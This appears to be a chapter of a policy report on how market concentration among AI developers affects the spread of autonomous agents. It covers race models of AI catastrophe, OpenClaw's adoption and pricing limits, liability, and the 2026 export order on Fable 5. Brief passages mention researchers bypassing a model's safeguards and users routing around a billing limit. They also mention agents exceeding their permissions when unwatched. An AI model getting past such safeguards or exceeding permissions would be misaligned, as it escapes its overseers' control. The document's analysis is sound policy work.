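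Network effects, in which each customer gains from others using the product, can reverse the ranking more easily. Agents may have network effects because wider use generates data that developers can use to improve the model. Gui and Dai (2026) call this loop the "AI flywheel" in *Power Couple?*. Suppose each agent a firm sells makes its product worth 0.6 more to each of its customers. A monopolist would then sell 100 agents. Four firms that kept their data to themselves would sell about 84 in total, because each would learn from only a quarter of the customers. The four-firm market is also unstable, since once one firm sells 100, the others can't cover their costs. But if the four firms shared their data, they would sell 160, and concentration would again mean fewer agents.

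Firms that hope to become dominant may sell below cost. Suppose an agent costs 20 to supply, and each customer won today brings 30 of profit later because switching is difficult. A firm will then act as though an agent cost −10 to supply. Four such firms sell 88 agents at a price of 12, which is more agents than the competitive market sells in the first example. A firm that already has every customer has no reason to sell below cost to gain market share, and it can raise its price. The prospect of dominance can therefore make agents spread quickly, even if dominance itself would later slow their spread. By then, some customers may no longer have the staff to do the work themselves.

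### The number of agents and the autonomy of each

These examples concern the number of agents, but a developer also decides how much each agent can do without approval. Economists would treat this as a choice of quality, although more autonomy is not always better. In Michael Spence's 1975 model, a monopolist that chooses both price and quality sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the product became slightly worse or more expensive. Keener customers would buy anyway, so the price doesn't reveal how much they value quality.

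Suppose an extra hour of unattended work costs the developer $4 per customer. If the marginal buyer values the hour at $6 and the average buyer values it at $2, the developer can add it and raise the price by $6. The developer gains $2 per customer, and the average buyer loses $4. If the marginal buyer instead values the hour at $2 and the average buyer at $6, the developer leaves it out because it could raise the price by only $2, even though customers as a group would gain from the extra hour.

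If the marginal buyer of an agent is a bank that insists on approving each payment, while most existing customers are programmers who want fewer interruptions, a monopolist would offer less autonomy than its average customer wants. If the marginal buyer is instead an employer who would buy an agent only if it replaced several hours of paid work, the monopolist would offer more autonomy than the average customer wants. A regulator can't tell from prices which case applies, because prices don't show what the average customer wants.

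Concentration also changes which customer is marginal. In the first example, a monopolist's marginal buyer is the 40th keenest customer, whereas a competitive industry's is the 80th. If the customers who pay most for agents also care most about autonomy, a monopolist has reason to sell fewer agents that each do more alone. For example, a monopolist's 40 agents, each working unattended for three hours a day, would do 120 hours of unsupervised work, 50% more than the 80 hours done by a competitive industry's 80 agents working unattended for one hour each. This result depends on customers' tastes, and *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly 2003) argues that past versions of the monopoly model did not fully specify those.

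In practice, developers offer several levels of autonomy. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist that sells a range of qualities because it can't tell buyers apart before they choose. Suppose half the customers are keen and value each hour an agent runs unattended at 10, while the other half are cautious and value it at 8. A run of *h* hours costs the developer *h*²/2, since a longer run has a longer record to resend at each step. Competing firms would sell ten-hour runs to the keen customers and eight-hour runs to the cautious ones. A monopolist would still sell ten-hour runs to the keen customers but would shorten the cautious customers' runs to six hours, so that keen customers wouldn't choose the cheaper version. In this example, monopoly reduces autonomy only for the customers who value it less.

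Developers may neglect harm to outsiders, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a market failure. In Tsoy's economic model, they may underinvest in safety even when the harm falls on their own customers. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents such as unqualified legal advice. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. The analysis leaves out catastrophes, but for ordinary errors it suggests that a concentrated supply of AI models could leave much of the safety work to the firms, which have less control over them.

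### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition as a race to build the first powerful AI, without customers or prices. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

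A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* is less than *en*, and it rises with the number of teams *n* and their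 enmity *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
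| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes risks when a rival is close behind.

However, public information can be safer than private information when *µ* and enmity are both low. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. More teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and *µ* is high. At *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

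Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, which supports the optimistic view of concentration. Their model fits developers' own research better than their products. A developer that stops reviewing its research agents' work to finish a model sooner trades safety for speed, as the model describes. But a developer that removes approvals from a product does so partly for sales, which continue after any race is over. The model also can't explain why a monopolist might promote autonomy, because in it a team without rivals would always choose complete safety.

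### Recent models of competing developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make a race riskier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

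The model also weakens the case for limiting developers' computing power when there are few firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in such a market it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar race. The example covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

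With *N* developers, a single developer will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative danger by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival helps to win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Under a rule that bound all developers equally, the delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of *r*. For three developers, the threshold is 8.3% without such a rule and 0.25% with it.

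| Developers | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures for three developers are assumptions that Gan used to calibrate the model, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. When Gan assumed a 25% risk for three racing developers instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21. The main calculations also divide a fixed amount of danger among the developers, however many there are. If each new developer adds more danger, each may do less research as the number of developers grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

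Gan's results are relevant to Anthropic's claim that one company pausing alone would achieve much less than a coordinated pause. If one of three developers cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it is a large benefit for one company to produce alone.

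The number of developers matters less if none of them can get ahead. Gan calculates that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. In practice, they would publish late and withhold some findings. Publication could also weaken the chokepoint by helping other firms build strong models.

Two developers may slow down without a binding rule, but only if they expect a large enough danger to their own profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops when it gets too far ahead and waits for safety research or its rival to catch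 up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Firms in their model keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond if it sees the other accelerate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually increases the danger, because teams choose their precautions once and can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's account of information is more realistic for frontier developers, which release new models every few months and watch one another closely.

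Gui and Dai reach the opposite conclusion about dominance. Their paper is about AI's demand for electricity, but an extension of their model compares one developer with two that choose their capabilities and then their prices. Competition makes extra capability less profitable, because the developers share the market and because revenue grows more slowly when both improve. A dominant developer therefore has stronger reasons to expand its computing, even using power from fossil fuels. But when demand for AI is high enough, they find that both competitors also develop frontier capabilities.

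The first example in this economics chapter, which has 40 agents, illustrates why. An improvement that makes agents worth 10 more to every customer raises the monopolist's profit by 425. For one of four Cournot firms, making the improvement adds 320 to profit if its rivals don't make it and 224 if they all do. If the improvement costs 350, only the monopolist will pay for it.

The models differ in why capability is valuable to a developer. In race models, a developer gains largely by beating rivals to a prize, so it hurries more when it has more rivals. In Gui and Dai's model, a developer gains by selling a better product, and a dominant developer keeps more of the gain. Frontier developers have both motives. OpenAI's chief scientist defended research on self-improvement as the only way to stay at the frontier, a reason that depends on having rivals. A monopolist would also want the revenue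 from customers who delegate longer tasks.

### Assumptions that change the prediction

None of these models includes autonomy as a separate choice, so applying them to it takes judgment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists how market forces shape the design and spread of agents among the open questions for economists. Buchanan's result best fits an established monopolist that charges one price to customers who already know what they want. Today's frontier developers charge different customers different prices, advertise heavily and still compete for market share, so concentration probably restrains the sale of autonomy much less than the basic example suggests. The race models fit the developers' internal research better, where fewer developers would probably mean less haste.

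| Assumption about | Concentration slows autonomy if | Concentration speeds it up, or fails to slow it, if |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | A dominant developer charges everyone the same price per use and limits sales to keep that price high. | It charges each customer what they will pay, or takes its profit as a fixed fee. |
| Advertising | Customers already know how much autonomy they want. | Advertising makes people want agents in general, and only a large developer gains enough to pay for it. |
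| Unit costs | A small developer can supply an agent almost as cheaply as a large one. | Dividing the market among several developers makes each agent much more expensive. |
| Network effects | Competing developers share data, so their customers lose little from the division of the market. | Each developer's product improves only with its own customers' data. |
| Market share | One developer has already won and can raise its prices. | Several developers sell below cost in the hope of becoming dominant. |
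| The marginal buyer | This customer wants to approve what the agent does. | This customer will pay only for an agent that works unattended. |
| The reward for capability | Most of it goes to whoever gets there first, so each extra rival adds haste. | Most of it comes from selling a better product, and a dominant developer keeps more of the proceeds. |
| Fear of disaster | The few developers expect a disaster to ruin them and can see one another's progress. | They think the risk to their own profits is small, or can hide their progress. |

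## What the spread of agents so far shows

No published study isolates the effect of concentration on autonomy. An ideal study would compare markets with the same models, prices and customers but different numbers of frontier developers, but no such markets exist. In every possible comparison, something else also differed, most often the quality of the models.

### OpenClaw, an agent from outside the frontier developers

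Hobbyists were running agents before frontier developers sold many of them. In spring 2023, a free program called AutoGPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. AutoGPT became famous within weeks, but it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal, and interest faded. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, compares AutoGPT's moment to the arrival of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread in early 2026.

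The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, as a side project in November 2025. He renamed it twice in three days in late January, the first time because Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and works in the background on email, calendars, files and code. A user who leaves it running all day is close to an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale.

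Estimates of its reach are hard to reconcile. *Governance by Design* (2026) puts it at over 2 million monthly users in March, based on downloads and visits to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* gives 3.2 million by early May, without saying how the figure was reached. But in April The Next Web cited an estimate of only about 135,000 running copies. If the March and April figures are both roughly right, about one user in 15 had an agent running in April. Many of the others had probably tried it and stopped.

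Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that interest in OpenClaw also cooled substantially after a peak in March. Its GitHub page gained about 50,000 stars a month in March and April but about 11,000 a month over the summer, reaching 388,000 by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure curiosity better than use.

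OpenClaw is a harness, and each user has to choose a model to run it, as Gordon explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026). Claude was the favourite, partly because of its price. According to VentureBeat, a $20 subscription could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars at the ordinary rate per token. But OpenClaw didn't depend on American models. On 30 January it began offering Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for free, according to The Star's *‘Value for money’* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) found that a Chinese model did two tasks for about 14 cents, while an overseas model did the same two tasks for $9.

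OpenClaw's success suggests that many people want agents to have autonomy even when no frontier developer is promoting it. Steinberger gave the software away and had little to gain from longer runs. Yet the project's maintainers faced the same pressure as commercial developers. GitHub reports that users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on which files the agent could access. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that companies often copy open-source agents or build on their code, so the maintainers' choices matter beyond OpenClaw.

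### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI embraced OpenClaw, hiring its developer, Steinberger, in February 2026. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would keep supporting the project under an independent foundation (quoted in Mijares Torres (2026), *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). On 2 May, OpenAI let people run OpenClaw on their ChatGPT subscriptions. The Next Web calculated that $23 a month, including $3 for hosting, bought work that would cost hundreds of dollars through OpenAI's API. The code editor Zed has a similar arrangement. Later in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex for free, according to Axios.

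OpenAI promoted OpenClaw through pricing despite its poor security record. Security researchers had found more than 30,000 copies open to the internet without a password, and 824 malicious programs among the 10,700 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, or about one in 13. The maintainers had fixed the known flaws by May, but many people were still running old versions.

Anthropic's April limit, which stopped subscribers from running outside agents at a flat rate, was less strict than it seemed. Claude Code was exempt, and The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* reports that subscribers could still run OpenClaw by routing it through Claude Code. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit that would have closed this route on 15 June. It paused the plan just before then and told subscribers in a notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with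 your Claude plan*, that outside apps would still count towards their normal limits.

The pause did not restore everything. In July a blogger at Invidious Musings logged in to Pi, an outside harness, with a Claude subscription and saw a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage per token. The price apparently depended on whether an outside agent ran through Anthropic's own software or connected directly. In October Anthropic added credits for people who build their own agents. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for individual Max subscribers, but nothing for the cheaper Pro plan.

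The Decoder attributes the June reversal partly to possible price cuts at OpenAI and partly to Anthropic's coming stock market listing. Anthropic didn't confirm either motive, but the sequence of events fits Kraakman's concern about customers who can go elsewhere.

### Whether the limits reduced autonomy

A subscriber who lost flat-rate access in April could pay more, run agents less, move to Claude Code or switch to another model. Of these, only running agents less would clearly reduce unsupervised work. A heavy user who is also an analyst wrote in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* that the new charges came to $25 to $50 a day and called them unacceptable. That is $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, or roughly four to eight times the price of a $200 subscription. Some people must have cut back at such prices.

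Axios reported in April that others were considering models they could run on their own computers, and in May that angry subscribers claimed to be switching to Codex. Neither option requires them to supervise an agent more closely. Codex users can grant full access, and a model on someone's own computer has no provider that can restrict its use. Someone who moved to Claude Code could choose bypass mode and check as little as before.

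The limit therefore probably shifted more autonomous agent use elsewhere than it stopped, but the evidence is a handful of individual accounts. The fall in interest in OpenClaw doesn't settle the question, because interest peaked in March, before the limit began in April. A better test would be to count how many hours the same subscribers' agents ran, on any product, from March to May. Anthropic could count the hours on Claude, but not those of subscribers who left.

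The move may still have made some users safer. Claude Code lets users choose between permission modes, whereas a careless OpenClaw user could expose a whole computer to strangers. But Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, attributed the move to limited capacity and said Anthropic was giving priority to customers using its own products and API.

### Reach and use

A frontier developer can release an agent to millions of people at once. In July 2025 OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT's paid plans that could browse websites and fill in forms. The Information later reported that the agent's weekly users had fallen from about 4 million soon after the launch to fewer than 1 million. OpenAI had a very large audience and strong reasons to promote the product, but most people who tried it apparently didn't find enough for it to do.

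Office software shows a similar gap between reach and use. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had sold 15 million seats for its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, compared with more than 450 million paid business seats for the underlying office software. So about one seat in 30 had the full assistant. Presumably even fewer people delegated work to an agent, since the subscription also covers drafting and summarising, and employers buy some seats that nobody uses.

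Even so, a dominant company can spread autonomy further with a weak launch than a start-up can with a very successful one. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If 1% of them used an agent, that would be 8 million people, two and a half times the highest estimate for OpenClaw.

China is a point of comparison because more firms supply capable models there. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Gordon reports that the largest Chinese cloud companies all adopted OpenClaw or a version of it within weeks, and that local governments offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). Alibaba released a phone app for people who couldn't write code. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, quotes someone as saying that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired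 if you don't use OpenClaw".

The economic models predict that competition will bring this kind of rush, with many firms, low prices and fast adoption. But the grants and the public's enthusiasm for new technology could have produced much of it even with a single supplier. Beijing also discouraged some adoption, warning government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

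Western employers have been more cautious. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, concedes that use of continuously running agents "remains limited" almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, and that most organisations' IT departments ban such software by default. Lin was announcing a product meant to overcome those bans, and so had a reason to exaggerate them. But OpenClaw's supporters would normally rather advertise its popularity, so the admission is fairly credible. If it is right, IT departments have restricted this kind of agent at work far more than frontier developers have.

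### How soon others followed

If rivals can offer the same autonomy within weeks, a leading developer gains little time by holding it back. Several of the gaps between leading developers and their rivals in 2026 were short.

| What came first | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw attracts wide attention, late January | Tencent, MiniMax, Moonshot and others have similar agents by mid-March | Under two months |
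| Anthropic adds auto mode to Claude Code, March | OpenAI adds Auto-review to Codex, April | About a month |
| Anthropic launches Fable 5, June | Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals it on key benchmarks, July | About a month |
| Anthropic announces Mythos, April | OpenAI releases a model with critical hacking abilities, September | Five months |

A launch date doesn't show that a product works as well as its competitors. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with Fable, and also reports that Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking skills. The comparison and Amodei's estimate could both be right, because a model can match another on general benchmarks and still lag in one specialised skill. It can also lag at working coherently for days, which matters most for autonomy and which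 benchmarks made up of short tasks barely test.

However, many customers don't need the best model. In July the five models that processed the most tokens each week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's traffic probably overstates the share of cheap models, because it excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or the large cloud providers. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of that traffic, nonetheless treats it as a representative sample of how people use models.

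Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of revenue. CFR reports that Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. A model sold at a tenth of the price has to process ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Tokens are the better measure of how much work agents do, and by that measure more of that work bypasses the chokepoint than the frontier developers' revenue suggests.

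Followers can also get a harness for free. In July, SpaceXAI published the code of Grok Build, its coding agent. A small firm can combine such a harness with an open-weight model and choose its own approval rules.

Restraint might still delay rivals by more than these short gaps suggest, because some followers learn from the leader's released products. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 16 million of Claude's outputs to train their own models, according to Caixin Global. A rival can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access, so one that caught up a month after a release might have needed longer without it. The longest gap in the table followed Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general use. That fits this explanation, but it is only one case, and it involves hacking skills and a different follower.

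Promotion by the leading developers may have determined how quickly autonomous coding agents spread, although OpenAI's users were already frustrated with approval requests. Steinberger moved first on personal assistants that run all day, and the large companies followed.

### Acquisitions and shared standards

Large companies can speed up an agent's spread by buying the start-up behind it or hiring its founder. Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026) reports that Steinberger had caught the attention of both Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He wrote on his blog, steipete.me, that he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which would take access to the newest models and more thought about safety. He chose OpenAI because he thought it was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone.

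Other companies have made similar deals. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive. Four months later it released its coding agent, Antigravity. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 and has since launched it as a desktop agent. Each deal gave a small team's agent, or its builders, access to a much larger company's customers and money.

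A buyer could also slow an agent down by shelving it or by adding checks to protect a valuable brand. OpenClaw did gain checks after OpenAI began supporting it. Franzen lists stronger sandboxing, approval controls and auditing among the additions in version 2.0, released in August. Demand from employers is a likelier reason for these checks than pressure from OpenAI, since the new version was meant for companies whose IT departments had been refusing the old one.

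Shared technical standards spread autonomy more widely than any single deal, because every developer can use them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Connecting 30 agents to 1,000 tools takes up to 30,000 separate connections without a standard, but only 1,030 implementations with one, because each agent and each tool needs to support the standard only once.

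MCP also helps the leaders' rivals. OpenClaw supports it and added the MCP Apps extension in its October release, *v2026.10.1*. A company that has connected its tools through MCP can more easily replace Claude with an open-weight model. So Anthropic gave up some control over its customers by sharing the protocol, and in return its own agents could use tools other firms had connected.

MCP could also be used to restrain agents. It lets a tool's maker label an action as read-only or destructive, and whoever writes the harness decides whether to require approval for the destructive ones. But the labels are only hints, and a careless or dishonest maker can mislabel an action.

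Frontier developers have kept other parts of their agents closed. OpenAI encrypts its models' hidden reasoning, so a customer can't hand it to another company's model halfway through a job. A Mozilla AI post, *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep that reasoning between steps and compress long records. The post advertises a competing product, but the lock-in it describes is real and matters most for long runs, which build up the most reasoning.

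In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents from many developers could achieve together. They used AI systems to play the developers, some building general agents and others building specialists. No specialist scored above 35% on a test of general assistance, but a system that split each task among the specialists scored 70%, 12 percentage points more than the median general agent. On a test consisting only of web searches, combining agents could cost more and do worse.

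The experiment measured accuracy, not autonomy, so it can't show that a less concentrated market would let agents work with less supervision. It does show how a market can look open and still have a chokepoint, since all the agents in the experiment ran on one of two OpenAI models, no matter who had supposedly built them.

### Better models as a rival explanation

Perhaps agents spread because models improved, and neither concentration nor promotion made much difference. AutoGPT and OpenClaw support this view. Both were free and put a model in a loop with tools, but only OpenClaw had models that could reliably finish everyday jobs. The market for the best models was more concentrated in spring 2023, when agents failed to spread, because OpenAI was further ahead of its rivals than any developer was in 2026. But the 2023 models couldn't do the work, so the comparison is almost no evidence about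 the effect of concentration. The falling use of ChatGPT's agent also supports this view, because the product had a huge audience but was not yet useful enough.

Better models can't explain differences between people who had access to the same models at the same time. In April 2026, the price of running OpenClaw on Claude rose several-fold for heavy users while the model stayed the same, and at least some of them changed their behavior. In March, people in China took up OpenClaw more eagerly than people in the West, often with models weaker than the best American ones. Price, distribution and employers' rules must account for much of that difference. The smooth growth in the length of the longest Claude Code turns also counts against a purely technical explanation.

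The quality of models also depends partly on what developers want to sell. Frontier developers chose to train models for long tasks with tools, and the customers who delegate such tasks are their most valuable. If they had put the same effort into models that answer questions well but lose track after an hour, people would have had less reason to leave an agent running, whatever the default settings or the price. Other firms might have built long-running models instead, but OpenClaw's early preference for Claude suggests that those models would have been weaker at first.

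## Whether outsiders can make reluctant gatekeepers restrain

If developers won't restrain agents' autonomy voluntarily, a government, court or insurer might make them, and having few firms to oversee makes that easier. This is the main reply to people who doubt the gatekeepers' motives. But most of the measures that outsiders used or proposed in 2026 concern what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and have little effect on how long a customer leaves it unsupervised.

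### Liability for agents' harms

Liability affects autonomy more directly than most other instruments because courts award damages for what an agent did, even if it took no special skill. Suppose a long agent run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500,000 of damage to an outsider, an expected harm of $50. Requiring approvals at the riskiest steps would reduce that harm by $40 but cost the developer $15 in lost profit. A developer that pays for all the damage will add the approvals. If victims can trace the harm and win in only a quarter of cases, the approvals save the developer $10, which is less than they cost, so it will leave them out.

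The company that deploys an agent is usually easier to sue than the developer of the model. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about a refund. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rulings like this give deployers a reason to supervise their agents, but they put pressure on developers only if deployers respond by buying less or demanding better controls.

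European law will soon extend liability further up the supply chain. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property and data, but not damage to data used for business, which is what a coding agent is most likely to delete.

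Insurers cannot charge less for supervised agents until they know how often supervised and unsupervised agents cause losses, and few insurers have those records. Some may instead decline to cover these losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

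The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could use the chokepoint. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

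The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

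The two sides disagreed about who was at fault. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using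 software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export.

That second point is the weakest part of the government's case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's parameters or code. The export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. This weakens a reply the government could make, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department often sends such confidential letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one so broad.

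A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the government let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to a set of security commitments. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

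One company withdrew a model worldwide on the day it received a single letter, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the chokepoint. But the government was worried about hacking, and none of the published terms for Fable 5's return limited how long the model could work without supervision. While Fable 5 was unavailable, customers could run their agents just as freely on Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's models or Kimi.

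The government may also not want restraint. An official who can order a developer to withdraw a model can also press it to remove a limit on autonomy. In 2026 the American government penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons, and four months later it ordered the company to withdraw a model.

### Review before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models. His advisers had disagreed about it. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, David Sacks, the former AI adviser, favoured little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on models like Mythos, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, preferred voluntary previews.

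After the June order against Fable, developers had reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) raises this doubt, and R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* calls the order the mandatory approval regime that Trump's executive order had said it was not creating. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. So a threat can have much the same effect as a law, but a developer can't tell in advance what the government will require.

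Reviewers could test for problems with autonomy, such as agents exceeding their permissions when nobody is watching. But they will probably focus on hacking and weapons, because Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security". Review before release also happens too early to catch many changes in autonomy. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code two months after it released Fable 5, so even a perfect review of the model in June would not have covered that decision.

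The EU's AI Act imposes duties that continue after release. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among these risks, alongside hacking, weapons and manipulation, but a developer can comply without making its agents ask for approval more often.

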